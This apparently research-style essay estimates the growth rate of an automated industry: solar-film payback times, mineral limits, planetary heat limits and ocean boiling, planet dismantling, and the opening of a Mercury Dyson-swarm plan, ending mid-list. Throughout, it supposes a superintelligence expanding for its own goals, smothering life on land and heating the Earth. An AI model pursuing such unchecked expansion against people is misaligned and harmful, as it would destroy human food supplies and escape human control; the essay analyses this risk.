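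Replacing fossil fuels slows growth more. At the costs projected for 2030, solar power with four hours of battery storage lowers the annual growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45, which gives a doubling time of about 18 months. With nuclear power it is about 17 months. Four hours of storage won't last a night, so an all-solar economy would grow more slowly than the 18-month figure implies. At today's costs, the doubling time is closer to two years than one, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026).

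### Starting from today's industry

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, whereas today's has too many shops and offices and too few machine tools. Binder calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that energy production could not double in the first two years after full automation, even if the economy reinvested everything above present consumption. With half of output reinvested and a half-year delay before new capital starts producing, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Machinery and metals could double within months because they start small, while power generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand. Demolishing shops and houses for their materials would save at most a few months.

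Industry using existing technology could also double faster than the 2017 tables suggest. Without human workers, companies would not need offices, canteens or driver's cabs. They could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since an economy that doubles every year will be a billion times larger by the time a 30-year machine fails. Some older production methods would also help if robots make labour cheap. Since 1947 American manufacturers have replaced workers with expensive equipment, which raised output per worker but more than halved the rate at which the equipment could reproduce itself. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder combines these changes and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. He thinks existing and historical methods cannot go much faster.

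Part of the reason is that delays matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose capital would grow at rate r if new equipment worked immediately, but each piece takes L years to come into use. The actual growth rate g then satisfies

g = r × e^(−g × L)

With a delay of half a year, r = 1 gives g = 0.70 and r = 10 gives g = 2.65, so capital that is ten times as productive grows less than four times as fast. At r = 10, capital doubles every 95 days, compared with every 25 days if there were no delay.

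An engineer who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* proposed getting around this by making everything smaller. Many industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size, and the engineer roughly estimated that a miniature industry would double in about five weeks. Ovens and electric motors don't scale this way, and the small machines would eventually have to build large ones.

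### A solar film that lasts one year

Every machine in the industry takes energy to make, so the industry cannot grow faster than its power supply can reproduce itself. Embodied energy is the energy used to make a kilogram of a material or a finished device from raw resources. A power system's embodied energy divided by its power output is its energy payback time, the time it must run to produce the energy used to make it. If all the power went into building more of the system, the doubling time would be 0.69 times the payback time. Large solar farms now have a payback time of about a year, so they could not double in less than about eight months.

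Making the same materials more efficiently would help only a little. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy needed to turn ore into metal or oil into plastic, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use at most about twice that minimum. Binder therefore looks for a system that uses far less material.

His design replaces the glass panel with a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which machines would unroll over the ground and pin down with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that each layer needs to be only half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Thin coatings of aluminium oxide keep out water. The film only has to last a year, because an industry that doubles every few weeks would have replaced it many times over by then.

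A square metre of film weighs about 100 grams, compared with more than 10 kilograms for an ordinary glass panel. It takes 4.1 million joules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts in a sunny place, so it pays back its own energy in

4.1 × 10⁶ ÷ 40 ≈ 100,000 seconds

or about 28 hours.

Cables, voltage converters and batteries add much more. The table gives Binder's figures, in millions of joules per watt of average delivered power, for a system with overnight storage and a 1,000 km transmission line.

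| Part of the system | Today's processes | Thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Solar film | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Cables, converters and transmission | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Storage | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Payback time | 10 days | 3 days |

Nearly two thirds of the energy goes into transmitting the power. The payback time falls to about four days if factories use the power where it is generated, and rises to 28 days if it has to travel 3,000 km. The batteries store power by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They lose almost half of the energy they store, but obtaining the ore takes very little energy.

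Nobody has built this system. Companies have not yet made double-layer perovskite cells at scale, and the catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, not a year. The film is so light that a strong gale might pull on it with a hundred times its weight, and eleven grams of staples per square metre may not hold it. Binder designed the system with help from the AI model Claude and warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously. The total payback time is more reliable than the figures for individual components, because no single component dominates it. Doubling the weight of the film would add less than two days.

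### Counting the factories

The ten-day figure leaves out the energy needed to build the factories. This energy hardly matters for a factory that runs for decades, because it is spread over so much output. But in an industry growing at rate g, the average machine is only 1 ÷ g old. If that is a few weeks, the machine has made little so far, so the energy used to build it matters more.

For each step of production, Binder estimates how long a plant must run before the energy in its products equals the energy in the plant. An aluminium smelting cell embodies 2.6 trillion joules and produces metal embodying 62 trillion joules a year, so it breaks even after about 16 days. For a plant that makes silicon power switches, the figure is 150 days. Adding up all the steps gives a payback time of

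T = 10.4 + 154 × g

where T is in days and g is the growth rate per day. Since g cannot be higher than 1 ÷ T, the highest possible rate satisfies

154g² + 10.4g − 1 = 0

which gives g = 0.054, or a doubling every 13 days.

Making materials and building plants also takes time. A new smelting cell, for example, must heat up slowly so that its lining doesn't crack. With these delays, the shortest doubling time is 16 days, or 23 days for a version that has no storage and works only in daylight. Even with up to 12 days of transport at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time is still about a month or less. It is also about a month if the calculation ignores delays but uses the equipment of today's factories instead of Binder's lighter designs.

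All this concerns only the power supply. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which need much longer supply chains. Energy therefore limits this design to doubling every two to three weeks at best, and the whole industry might take longer.

### Which minerals run short

Binder compares the metals and other elements his system needs with what geologists have found. Reserves are deposits that miners could extract at a profit now. Resources also include known or likely deposits that may become worth mining later. The figures are in millions of tonnes. Six petawatts (6,000 terawatts) is his estimate for covering all the Earth's land.

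| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | no figure |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | no figure |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |

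Caesium and iodine would run out first, at 60 to 70 terawatts, which is less than two doublings above the starting point. Neither shortage looks likely to stop the growth, because seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it takes more energy, and engineers could probably make the light-absorbing crystals without caesium. Tin reserves would last until about 500 terawatts.

Copper is a bigger problem. By Binder's figures, the system would use up all copper reserves at 1,100 terawatts and all the listed resources at 1,700, less than a third of the way to 6,000, although he writes that copper would become a limit only once the film covered most of the land. Undiscovered deposits might bring the total to 5 or 6 billion tonnes, which is barely enough. In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the atoms sit inside ordinary minerals instead of separate grains of ore, and extracting them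 could take hundreds of times as much energy. The simplest solution is to use aluminium, which is far more abundant. An aluminium cable needs a cross-section about 1.6 times as large to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

Digging fast enough might be harder than finding the ore. The last doubling would use half of all the copper, about 2.6 billion tonnes. Miners now process around 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, so getting this copper would require moving more than 500 billion tonnes of rock in about three weeks, more than all human industry now moves in a year.

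### Covering the land

Going from 18 terawatts, slightly less than humanity uses now, to 6,000 terawatts takes

log₂(6,000 ÷ 18) ≈ 8.4 doublings

That would take under a decade at one doubling a year, or about half a year at one doubling every three weeks. If the first two doublings were as slow as Binder expects for today's industry and the rest took a year each, it would take about 13 years. A superintelligence could instead start with a single gigawatt of the new film and cover the land in about 16 months, after 22 or 23 doublings of three weeks each.

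The film would produce the full 6,000 terawatts, at 40 watts per square metre, only before losses in storage and transmission. With batteries and 1,000 km lines, Binder's design needs about 50% more film for each watt delivered, so covering all the land would deliver closer to 4,000 terawatts. This changes the timetable by only about half a doubling. Both figures also depend on the film working as well on mountains and ice sheets as in a desert.

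Half of the land would still be uncovered at the start of the last doubling, and seven eighths would be uncovered two doublings before that. The first stages might do relatively little harm, since the best sites are deserts, which get a lot of sunlight and have few plants. The Sahara alone could deliver about 250 terawatts, or 12 times the energy humans use now.

Beyond the deserts, the film would kill almost everything under it. Farmers lay black plastic over fields to kill weeds, and an opaque solar film would do the same to crops, grassland and any regrowth where machines had cleared forest to make room. Cropland and pasture supply most human food. More than half of the rain that falls on land normally returns to the air through plants and soil, and roughly half of that vapour falls on land again, often further inland. With the ground under plastic, most of the rain would run off to the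 sea, so the interiors of continents would dry out before the film reached them.

People could in principle survive on indoor crops. Eight billion people eat about one terawatt of food energy. If lamps turn half their power into light, crops store 1% of that light and people can eat half of each crop, feeding everyone would take about 400 terawatts, a tenth of what the film delivers. Keeping wild ecosystems alive indoors would take far more, because land plants use sunlight over most of the area the film would cover.

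The film would also produce a lot of waste. Replacing all of it every year would take about 10 billion tonnes of plastic each time, more than all the plastic that existed in 2020, and the perovskite layers contain lead. Once growth stopped, it would make sense to switch to heavier panels that last for decades.

The machines would use very little of the planet's matter. The iron, carbon and copper in the whole power system would weigh about 190 billion tonnes, less than a fifth of the dry mass of all living things. Land plants hold about 20 times as much carbon as the system would need. A robot industry could therefore destroy most life on land by taking its sunlight, like Freitas's grey lichens. The film would capture only about 5% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, so it would add much less heat than reactors of the same output, though this might not hold if the system grew further.

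### Why growth might be much slower

Readers of Binder's series most readily raise computer chips as a bottleneck. Chip plants take years to build, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of the capital and that an industry can compensate for long lead times by expanding chip production more. He also admitted that he had not studied chips in detail and that one of the broader industry categories in his tables could hide a bottleneck. Robots and power converters can use older kinds of chips, which are easier to make. The fast-growing economy in his tables devotes so little to computing and robots that making both ten times as expensive would lengthen its doubling time only from 11 months to 18. If replacing a worker took a thousand times as much computing as he assumes,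 growth could slow considerably, but he expects the slowdown to be brief because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

The economists Jones and Tonetti make the bottleneck argument for the whole economy. In their model, total output depends on the tasks that improve most slowly, which they call weak links. If the set of automated tasks stops growing, productivity growth falls sharply, even if machines keep getting better at the tasks they already do. In their baseline forecast, growth eventually explodes, but AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because the workers on the other tasks could move to that one. If a superintelligence could do every task, no weak link would need a human, but the machine that takes longest to build could still hold up the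 rest.

Most forecasters expect growth far slower than an industrial explosion. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute and academic economists, surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year. In a scenario where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, the median economist expected 3.5% growth by 2050 and the median AI expert 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. At 3.5% a year, 8.4 doublings would take almost 170 years.

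These forecasts differ from Binder's calculation partly because GDP measures the market value of goods and services, while his model tracks physical output. Goods that machines make in enormous numbers would become very cheap, so physical output could grow much faster than GDP. He also argues in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that forecasting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen. That seems to explain most of the gap, but the survey's fast scenario already includes machines that outperform people at most physical work, so many economists evidently expect other obstacles too. No economy has ever run without workers, so neither they nor Binder can test their view on one.

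Limited demand is a serious objection to continued growth if people remain in charge. Binder points out that bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, but that is only three or four doublings. Six thousand terawatts would be more than 700 kilowatts per person, over 70 times what the average American uses now, and it is hard to imagine what people would do with it. The objection doesn't apply to a superintelligence pursuing its own goals, because it would not need customers.

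A maximum growth rate is also a poor guide to what people will choose to do. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum added that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder, in the interview and elsewhere, points to competition as the reason countries would build the robots. If one country refuses, a rival that accepts them will have four times its industrial output after two years of annual doubling. Such rivalry could well push countries through the first few doublings, which could mostly fit in deserts, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to cover their own farmland.

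## Waste heat and the boiling of the oceans

Binder's solar film adds little heat, but it has to stop growing once it covers the land. To get much more power on Earth than the film supplies, a superintelligence would need reactors, or sunlight collected in space and beamed down. Both would add heat to the surface, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to keep growing until this heat stops it.

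### The argument in the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues in two short paragraphs that a superintelligence's industry could boil the oceans. Factories would build more factories and power plants, doubling repeatedly until they met a limit. The predicted limit is the rate at which the Earth can radiate heat before the machines melt. Fuel is not expected to run out first, because the oceans contain enough hydrogen for a great deal of fusion. A hotter planet radiates more heat, so the superintelligence would prefer to run its factories hot. The book's guess is that fusion plants and factories could work at a few hundred degrees or more, "Hot enough to boil the oceans." It gives no figure in watts and no timetable.

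They add that people might die sooner if the system first burned all living things for their chemical energy, which they equate to a week of incoming sunlight. That estimate is too high, because burning the biosphere would release about 2.2 × 10²² joules, which the Sun delivers to the Earth in about a day and a half.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists "Boiling the oceans as coolant" among the speculative technologies of a later chapter and refers readers to Freitas's paper on ecophagy. According to the supplement, the chapter is partly meant to give a sense of scale. Freitas's paper is only loosely relevant, since it uses heat mainly to work out how fast machines could consume the biosphere before the warming made them detectable. The physical argument is simple enough to check independently.

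### How soon growth would reach the limit

Mikhail Budyko, a Soviet climatologist, made the same argument decades before anyone applied it to AI. In a 1969 paper that Balbi and Lingam quote, he wrote that all the energy people use turns into heat. He calculated that, at the growth rate of the time, this heat would be comparable with the energy coming from the Sun in less than 200 years. His arithmetic was about right, since the world then used roughly 6 × 10¹² watts and energy use was growing by about 5% a year. But growth slowed, and Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the average from 1964 to 2024 at 2.1% a year. At that rate, energy use would take about another 400 years to equal absorbed sunlight.

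Balbi and Lingam give the most careful version of Budyko's argument. They treat all the energy people use as waste heat and point out that this simplification hardly matters. If only a tenth of it warmed the planet, growth in energy use would make up the difference in 230 years at 1% a year, or in about 15 years at 15%.

The papers that connect the argument to AI are weaker. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the Earth's surface would reach 100 °C in 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year. They take the 15% from the recent growth of data centres but apply it to all the energy humanity uses. Data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Starting from their actual consumption, the same growth rate gives a little over a century. (Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company, and the paper recommends building solar collectors in space.)

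Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, puts the thermodynamic limit less than 400 years away, or about 26 years after a superintelligence is invented. To grow in 26 years from its present level to match all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, energy use would have to double about every two years. Binder estimates that a robot industry would double faster than that, so 26 years is not an extreme figure, but it depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate.

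Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, give no number for their heat limit. They wrongly state that the Earth already sheds heat at close to its maximum rate. A warmer planet would radiate more. They also hope that AI could offset its own heat by eliminating human inefficiencies, such as badly routed ships and bureaucracy. All human energy use now warms the planet by about 0.01 °C, so eliminating all of it would offset very little heat from AI.

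Pueyo (2018) argues in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that a sufficiently advanced technology could recover scattered minerals and replace scarce biological products if it had enough energy. The separate shortages would then become one limit on energy, and the heat from using that energy would limit everything else. Pueyo also notes that nobody knows how well a superintelligent economy would cope with a hot planet.

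### Why reactors heat the planet more than panels

A fusion reactor adds more heat than the electricity it supplies. If it turns 40% of its heat into electricity, it releases 1.5 watts of waste heat for each watt of electricity. The electricity also becomes heat when someone uses it, so each useful watt adds 2.5 watts of new heat in total.

For a solar panel, which adds heat only by being darker than the ground it covers, the heat added for each watt of electricity (ignoring clouds) is

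(A − Aₛ) ÷ η

where A is the share of sunlight the ground reflects, Aₛ is the share the panel reflects and η is the share it turns into electricity. Take a panel that reflects 5% of the light and converts 20%. Over dark forest, which reflects about 12%, it adds 0.35 watts of heat per useful watt. Over bright desert sand, which reflects about 35%, it adds 1.5 watts. Zhu and Zhu call solar power "thermodynamically safe", but that is only roughly true over dark ground.

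Balbi and Lingam assume an idealised panel that converts all the light it absorbs, and they compare its reflectivity with the whole planet's, which is 30%. On those assumptions, a perfectly black panel adds 0.3 watts of heat per useful watt. However, clouds and air reflect about three quarters of the sunlight that the planet sends back to space, and panels on the ground can't absorb that light. Even black panels covering all the land and sea would add only about 25 watts per square metre, or 1.3 × 10¹⁶ watts in total. That would be disastrous for the climate, but boiling the oceans would take another source of power.

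### How much power it takes

The heat balance from the first section gives the power needed to hold the surface at a temperature T:

P = P☉ × ((T ÷ T₀)⁴ − 1)

With T at 373 kelvin (100 °C), T₀ at today's 288 kelvin and absorbed sunlight P☉ at 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, P is 2.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Nachtrieb and Smith get 4.3 × 10¹⁷ watts, about twice as much and about 22,000 times what humanity uses now, because they treat the Earth as a black body with no greenhouse effect. Such a planet starts at about 255 kelvin and loses heat more easily, so holding it at 100 °C takes more power.

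Farming would fail at a far lower power. In Live Science's *Could Earth's Oceans Ever Boil Away?*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather says that burning all known fossil fuels would not bring the surface anywhere near boiling, but that many bad effects would come long before that. Maize and wheat yields fall by several per cent for each degree of warming, and rice and maize set little grain if days exceed about 35 °C during flowering. No single temperature ends agriculture, but a reasonable rough mark for widespread crop failure is five degrees of global warming, which would mean more than five over most land. Farms in the far north might do better.

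The simple formula overstates the power needed to warm the Earth by 5 °C because it leaves out extra water vapour and melting ice. Climate scientists expect about 3 °C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps almost 4 watts per square metre. At that rate, 5 °C takes about 6.5 watts per square metre, or 3.3 × 10¹⁵ watts over the whole Earth.

| Condition | Added power | Compared with present use | Doublings from present use |
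|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C of warming | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ W | 170 times | 7 to 8 |
| Moist air can shed no more heat | 2–3.6 × 10¹⁶ W | 1,000–1,800 times | 10 to 11 |
| Surface at 100 °C, today's greenhouse effect | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ W | 11,000 times | 13 to 14 |
| Surface at 100 °C, no greenhouse effect | 4.3 × 10¹⁷ W | 22,000 times | 14 to 15 |
| Surface at 300 °C, no greenhouse effect | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ W | 150,000 times | 17 to 18 |

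### Why a wet planet can't simply run hot

On a planet with oceans, heat from the ground escapes to space less easily as the surface warms, whereas the last three rows assume that it escapes about as easily as it does now, or more easily. At ordinary temperatures, the amount of water vapour that air can hold doubles with about every 10 °C of warming. Vapour blocks infrared radiation, so as the air fills with it, the radiation that reaches space comes from higher and higher layers, whose temperature hardly depends on that of the ground. The planet's outgoing radiation therefore levels off at between 280 and 310 watts per square metre in most simple calculations, even as the surface goes on warming.

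The Earth now absorbs and radiates about 240 watts per square metre. According to a discussion on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, the planet is too far from the Sun for sunlight alone to push it past the runaway greenhouse limit. Reactors could supply the missing 40 to 70 watts per square metre. Past the limit, the surface would keep warming as long as the reactors ran, without reaching a new balance at 50 or 100 °C. Models that include regions of dry air tend to put the limit somewhat higher, because dry air lets more heat out.

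This process, called a runaway greenhouse, might continue even after the reactors stopped. In Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?*, the planetary scientist Colin Goldblatt says scientists used to think the evaporated water would rain back out. His group's newer calculations show that an atmosphere rich in vapour absorbs more sunlight and lets out less heat than scientists had thought. If enough of the ocean were in the air, sunlight alone might keep it there, although clouds could reflect enough light to prevent this.

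The warming would end only when the planet was hot enough to glow at wavelengths that water vapour lets through. MIT Technology Review's *How Likely Is a Runaway Greenhouse Effect on Earth?* puts that temperature at about 1,400 °C. Other accounts give 1,400 kelvin (about 1,100 °C), which would still destroy most factories.

This is a problem for the plan Yudkowsky and Soares describe. A dry planet at 300 °C could shed 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, so letting the surface heat up would allow machines to use much more power. A planet wrapped in steam can steadily shed only about a hundredth as much machine heat until it gets far hotter than 300 °C. To use a hot surface as a radiator, a superintelligence would first have to remove the water or find a way to send heat past it.

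### Emptying the oceans

Heating seawater from its average of about 4 °C to 100 °C takes 0.4 million joules per kilogram, and turning it into vapour takes another 2.3 million. For all the oceans, that comes to

1.4 × 10²¹ kg × 2.7 × 10⁶ J/kg ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ joules

Boiling the oceans away at 4.3 × 10¹⁷ watts would take about 300 years, even if no heat escaped to space. The surface would become lethal much sooner. The top 100 metres of the sea mix quickly, and if all the heat stayed there, that layer would reach 100 °C in about eleven months.

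The oceans would turn to vapour gradually as they warmed, rather than boil away at 100 °C like a pan of water. Water boils when its vapour pressure matches the total pressure above it, and vapour from a warming ocean adds to that pressure. With the surface at 100 °C and the air saturated, there would be about ten tonnes of vapour above each square metre, which is as much as all the air weighs now but only 0.4% of the ocean. At 300 °C, about a third of the ocean would be vapour. The last of the liquid would disappear only above 374 °C, where liquid water and vapour stop being distinct.

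Evaporating the oceans would, however, give a superintelligence a heat sink that it could use once. The water would absorb about 4 × 10²⁷ joules, which over ten years is about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ watts, or 100 times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. While the water lasted, machines submerged in it would stay no hotter than the water around them. This is probably the best case for "boiling the oceans as coolant", and the method would suit a system that was in a hurry and planned to leave afterwards.

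A shortage of fuel would not prevent any of this. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that fusing all the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in seawater would release 1.6 × 10³¹ joules. That is 4,000 times the energy needed to evaporate the oceans, and enough to supply 4.3 × 10¹⁷ watts for more than a million years. In their simulation, the deuterium still runs out around 2200, because demand keeps growing and the model leaves out heat. By their formulas, growth at 15% would bring the surface to 100 °C eighty years before the fuel ran out. By the time it ran out, the power released would be about 7 × 10²² watts, and the Earth's surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate that much.

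### The heat of computation

Much of the power might go into computing, and computing produces heat for a reason that better engineering cannot entirely remove. Erasing a bit of memory forces something that could have been in either of two states into one. The laws of physics don't allow the difference between the two states to vanish, so it ends up in the random motion of the surroundings, which is heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum:

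E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature (300 kelvin) E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A current AI chip uses around 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each arithmetic operation, nearly 200 million times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature. Each operation erases many bits, so efficiency can improve by less than that, perhaps 15 to 20 doublings. Still, computing could grow a great deal without producing more heat. A superintelligence that used its energy mainly for thinking could therefore stay below the heat limit much longer than one that used it mainly for smelting metal.

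It could also avoid erasing bits. In reversible computing, each step keeps enough information to run backwards, so a program can save its answer and then undo its intermediate steps instead of erasing their results. Landauer's limit doesn't apply to such steps. They still lose energy to friction or electrical resistance, but in many designs the loss per step falls in proportion to speed. In those designs, twice as many devices running at half the speed do the same computing with half the heat.

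Slower devices need more hardware to do the same work, and building that hardware takes energy and material. The system must also erase its mistakes, as well as old results unless its memory keeps growing. Reversible computing could still raise the amount of computing per watt by a large factor, though nobody can yet estimate that factor well. It would not reduce the heat from mining, smelting and transport. A system that always sought more computing would also presumably expand until it reached the heat limit again.

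Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, which makes cold places attractive for computing. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit at 30 kelvin is a tenth of that needed at 300 kelvin. Refrigerating computers on Earth would bring no gain, because even a perfect refrigerator uses nine joules of work for every joule of heat it moves from 30 to 300 kelvin. The total heat released would be the same as if the bit had been erased at 300 kelvin.

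Computers far from the Sun could radiate directly into cold space, but they would need enormous radiators, since a surface at 30 kelvin sheds only one ten-thousandth as much heat per square metre as one at 300 kelvin. For a fixed radiator area, the number of bits a computer can erase each second rises with the cube of the temperature. Running hot therefore allows more computing where area is scarce, as on a planet, while running cold allows more where energy is scarce and there is room to spread out.

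### Ways round the limit

Reflecting sunlight would help most at the lower thresholds. A shade in space that blocked 10% of the Sun's light would have to cover about 13 million square kilometres, an area larger than Europe. It would allow machines to release 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts with no change in the average temperature, and most crops could probably cope with 10% less light. That would delay the failure of farming by about two doublings. Blocking all sunlight would allow 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts at today's temperature, but no plants would grow outdoors.

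Giant radiators could help with the higher thresholds if they stood above most of the water vapour. A surface at 1,000 kelvin sheds 57,000 watts per square metre, so shedding 4.3 × 10¹⁷ watts would take 7.6 million square kilometres, about the area of Australia. The machines would have to run hot as well. Otherwise their heat would have to be pumped up to the radiators' temperature, and pumping it from 300 to 1,000 kelvin takes at least 2.3 joules of work per joule, so the radiators would have to shed more than three times as much heat. The coolant would also have to travel up through the atmosphere and back. It would probably be easier to put the machines above the atmosphere.

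Zhu and Zhu warn that cooling is difficult in space because heat can leave only by radiation. They estimate that orbital data centres using gigawatts of power would need radiators of several square kilometres. That is about right, since a flat panel at 300 kelvin radiating from both sides needs about 1.1 square kilometres per gigawatt. But unlike the Earth's surface, the radiating area in orbit can keep growing.

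Zhu and Zhu also worry about the heat from launches. A large methane-fuelled rocket burns roughly 500 million joules of fuel for each kilogram it puts into orbit. Equipment that used 100 watts per kilogram in orbit would use as much energy as its launch did in about two months. After that, it would have added less heat to the Earth than if it had run on the ground, provided that it used its power in space rather than beaming it down.

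### Whether the limit protects the Earth

Although all these ways round the limit favour leaving Earth, a superintelligence might still do much harm here before it left. Its power use would have to double about ten times to go from the level at which farming fails to the level that a bare planet at 300 °C could radiate. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or seven months at one every three weeks. The machines' own heat budget would not make them stop before the end of that range.

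How much a superintelligence would gain by continuing to expand its industry on Earth depends on how much industry it already had in space. If the two were the same size and grew at the same rate, ten more doublings on Earth would save it about one doubling time, because its total would be only twice what it had in space. If it had a thousandth as much industry in space as on Earth, Earth would provide nearly all its output until the heat limit, and giving that up would delay it by about ten doubling times. Yudkowsky and Soares call the Earth the most convenient planet to use up first because the AI starts there, and this seems right for the early doublings. A rival would strengthen the incentive to keep expanding on Earth, because even a few months' lead might decide who got the rest of the solar system.

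The heat limit could protect people only if the machines were as sensitive to heat as people are. Ordinary silicon chips fail above 150 to 200 °C, but simple silicon carbide circuits have run at 500 °C for more than a year in NASA tests. A superintelligence with unconstrained physical reach could presumably build machines that tolerate at least as much heat. To keep farming possible, someone would have to hold the machines to about 3 × 10¹⁵ watts, or not much more with a sunshade, even though they could physically use many times that.

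## Taking planets apart and collecting the Sun's output

Machines that outgrew the Earth's heat limit would have to move into space, and they might take the planet's matter with them. Most of the energy for this would go into lifting the matter against the Earth's gravity.

### The energy that holds a planet together

A planet's gravitational binding energy is the least energy needed to pull all of its matter apart against its own gravity. To work it out, imagine peeling the planet in thin layers from the outside and carrying each layer far away. The first layers cost the most per kilogram, because nearly the whole planet is still pulling on them. For a sphere with the same density throughout, the layers add up to

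U = 3GM² ÷ 5R

where G is the gravitational constant (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units), M is the planet's mass and R its radius. For the Earth this gives 2.2 × 10³² joules. The real figure is about 2.5 × 10³², because the iron core concentrates mass near the centre. That averages 42 million joules (42 MJ) per kilogram, about what a kilogram of petrol releases when it burns.

The table compares the Earth with other bodies, whose figures all come from the simple formula. The last column shows how long the Sun takes to radiate the same energy at 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

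| Body | Mass | Binding energy | Per kilogram | Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 7.3 × 10²² kg | 1.2 × 10²⁹ J | 1.7 MJ | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | 1.8 × 10³⁰ J | 5.5 MJ | 80 minutes |
| Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg | 2.5 × 10³² J | 42 MJ | about a week |
| Jupiter | 1.9 × 10²⁷ kg | 2 × 10³⁶ J | 1,100 MJ | 170 years |

### Why the Earth's own sunlight is not enough

The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output. If machines used all the light it intercepts to lift material into space, with no losses, they would need about 45 million years to supply the planet's gravitational binding energy. The planet would intercept less light as it shrank, which raises the total to about 75 million years. Removing only the crust would take about 340,000 years. Faster replication wouldn't help, because the machines would soon be using all the light that reaches the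 Earth.

Fusion could supply more, but the deuterium in seawater holds only about a fifteenth of the energy needed. Fusing the ordinary hydrogen in the oceans would yield about 400 times the energy needed, but no known reactor design can do this usefully. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assumes that a superintelligence could, since it proposes pulling hydrogen out of stars to fuse in reactors.

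Whatever the power source, the machines would still have to get rid of their waste heat. Suppose that it all leaves through the planet's surface, and that the surface is at 2,000 kelvin, hot enough to melt rock. Each square metre then radiates about 900,000 watts, and the whole Earth 4.6 × 10²⁰ watts. The time needed is

t = (5 ÷ 3) × W ÷ (4πR²σT⁴)

where W is the total waste heat, R is the starting radius and σ is the constant from the radiation law. The factor of 5/3 allows for the shrinking surface.

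| Share of the energy that does the lifting | Time for the Earth | Time for Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28,000 years | 1,400 years |
| 90% | 3,200 years | 160 years |
| 99% | 290 years | 14 years |

Launching rock white-hot would remove little of the waste heat, because heating and melting a kilogram of cold rock absorbs only about 2 MJ, compared with 42 MJ of lifting work, and most of the Earth's interior is already that hot. Motors in orbit could haul matter up on cables and release their heat in space, though nobody has made a cable strong enough for the Earth. Without such cables or something similar, dismantling the planet would take centuries at best, even with unlimited power. Removing the crust, which is half a per cent of the mass, would take only about 130 years at 50% efficiency.

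### The plan to use Mercury

Any faster schedule needs power beyond the small share of sunlight that reaches the Earth. The usual proposal is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing most of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star in this way. The review *Dyson spheres* explains that a solid shell wouldn't work, because gravity and light pressure would make it unstable and it would buckle.

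The best-known construction plan comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They wanted to show that a civilisation could use about six hours of the Sun's output to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy it could ever reach. To collect that much energy, they proposed dismantling Mercury, because it is close to the Sun, about 70% of it is metal, and lifting a kilogram off its surface takes only about 9 MJ.

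A sphere the size of Mercury's orbit has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over that area, comes to 3.9 kg per square metre, or a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. Most of it would be mirrors that focus sunlight onto engines or solar cells. The plan makes five assumptions:

- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful power on Mercury.
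- The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface.
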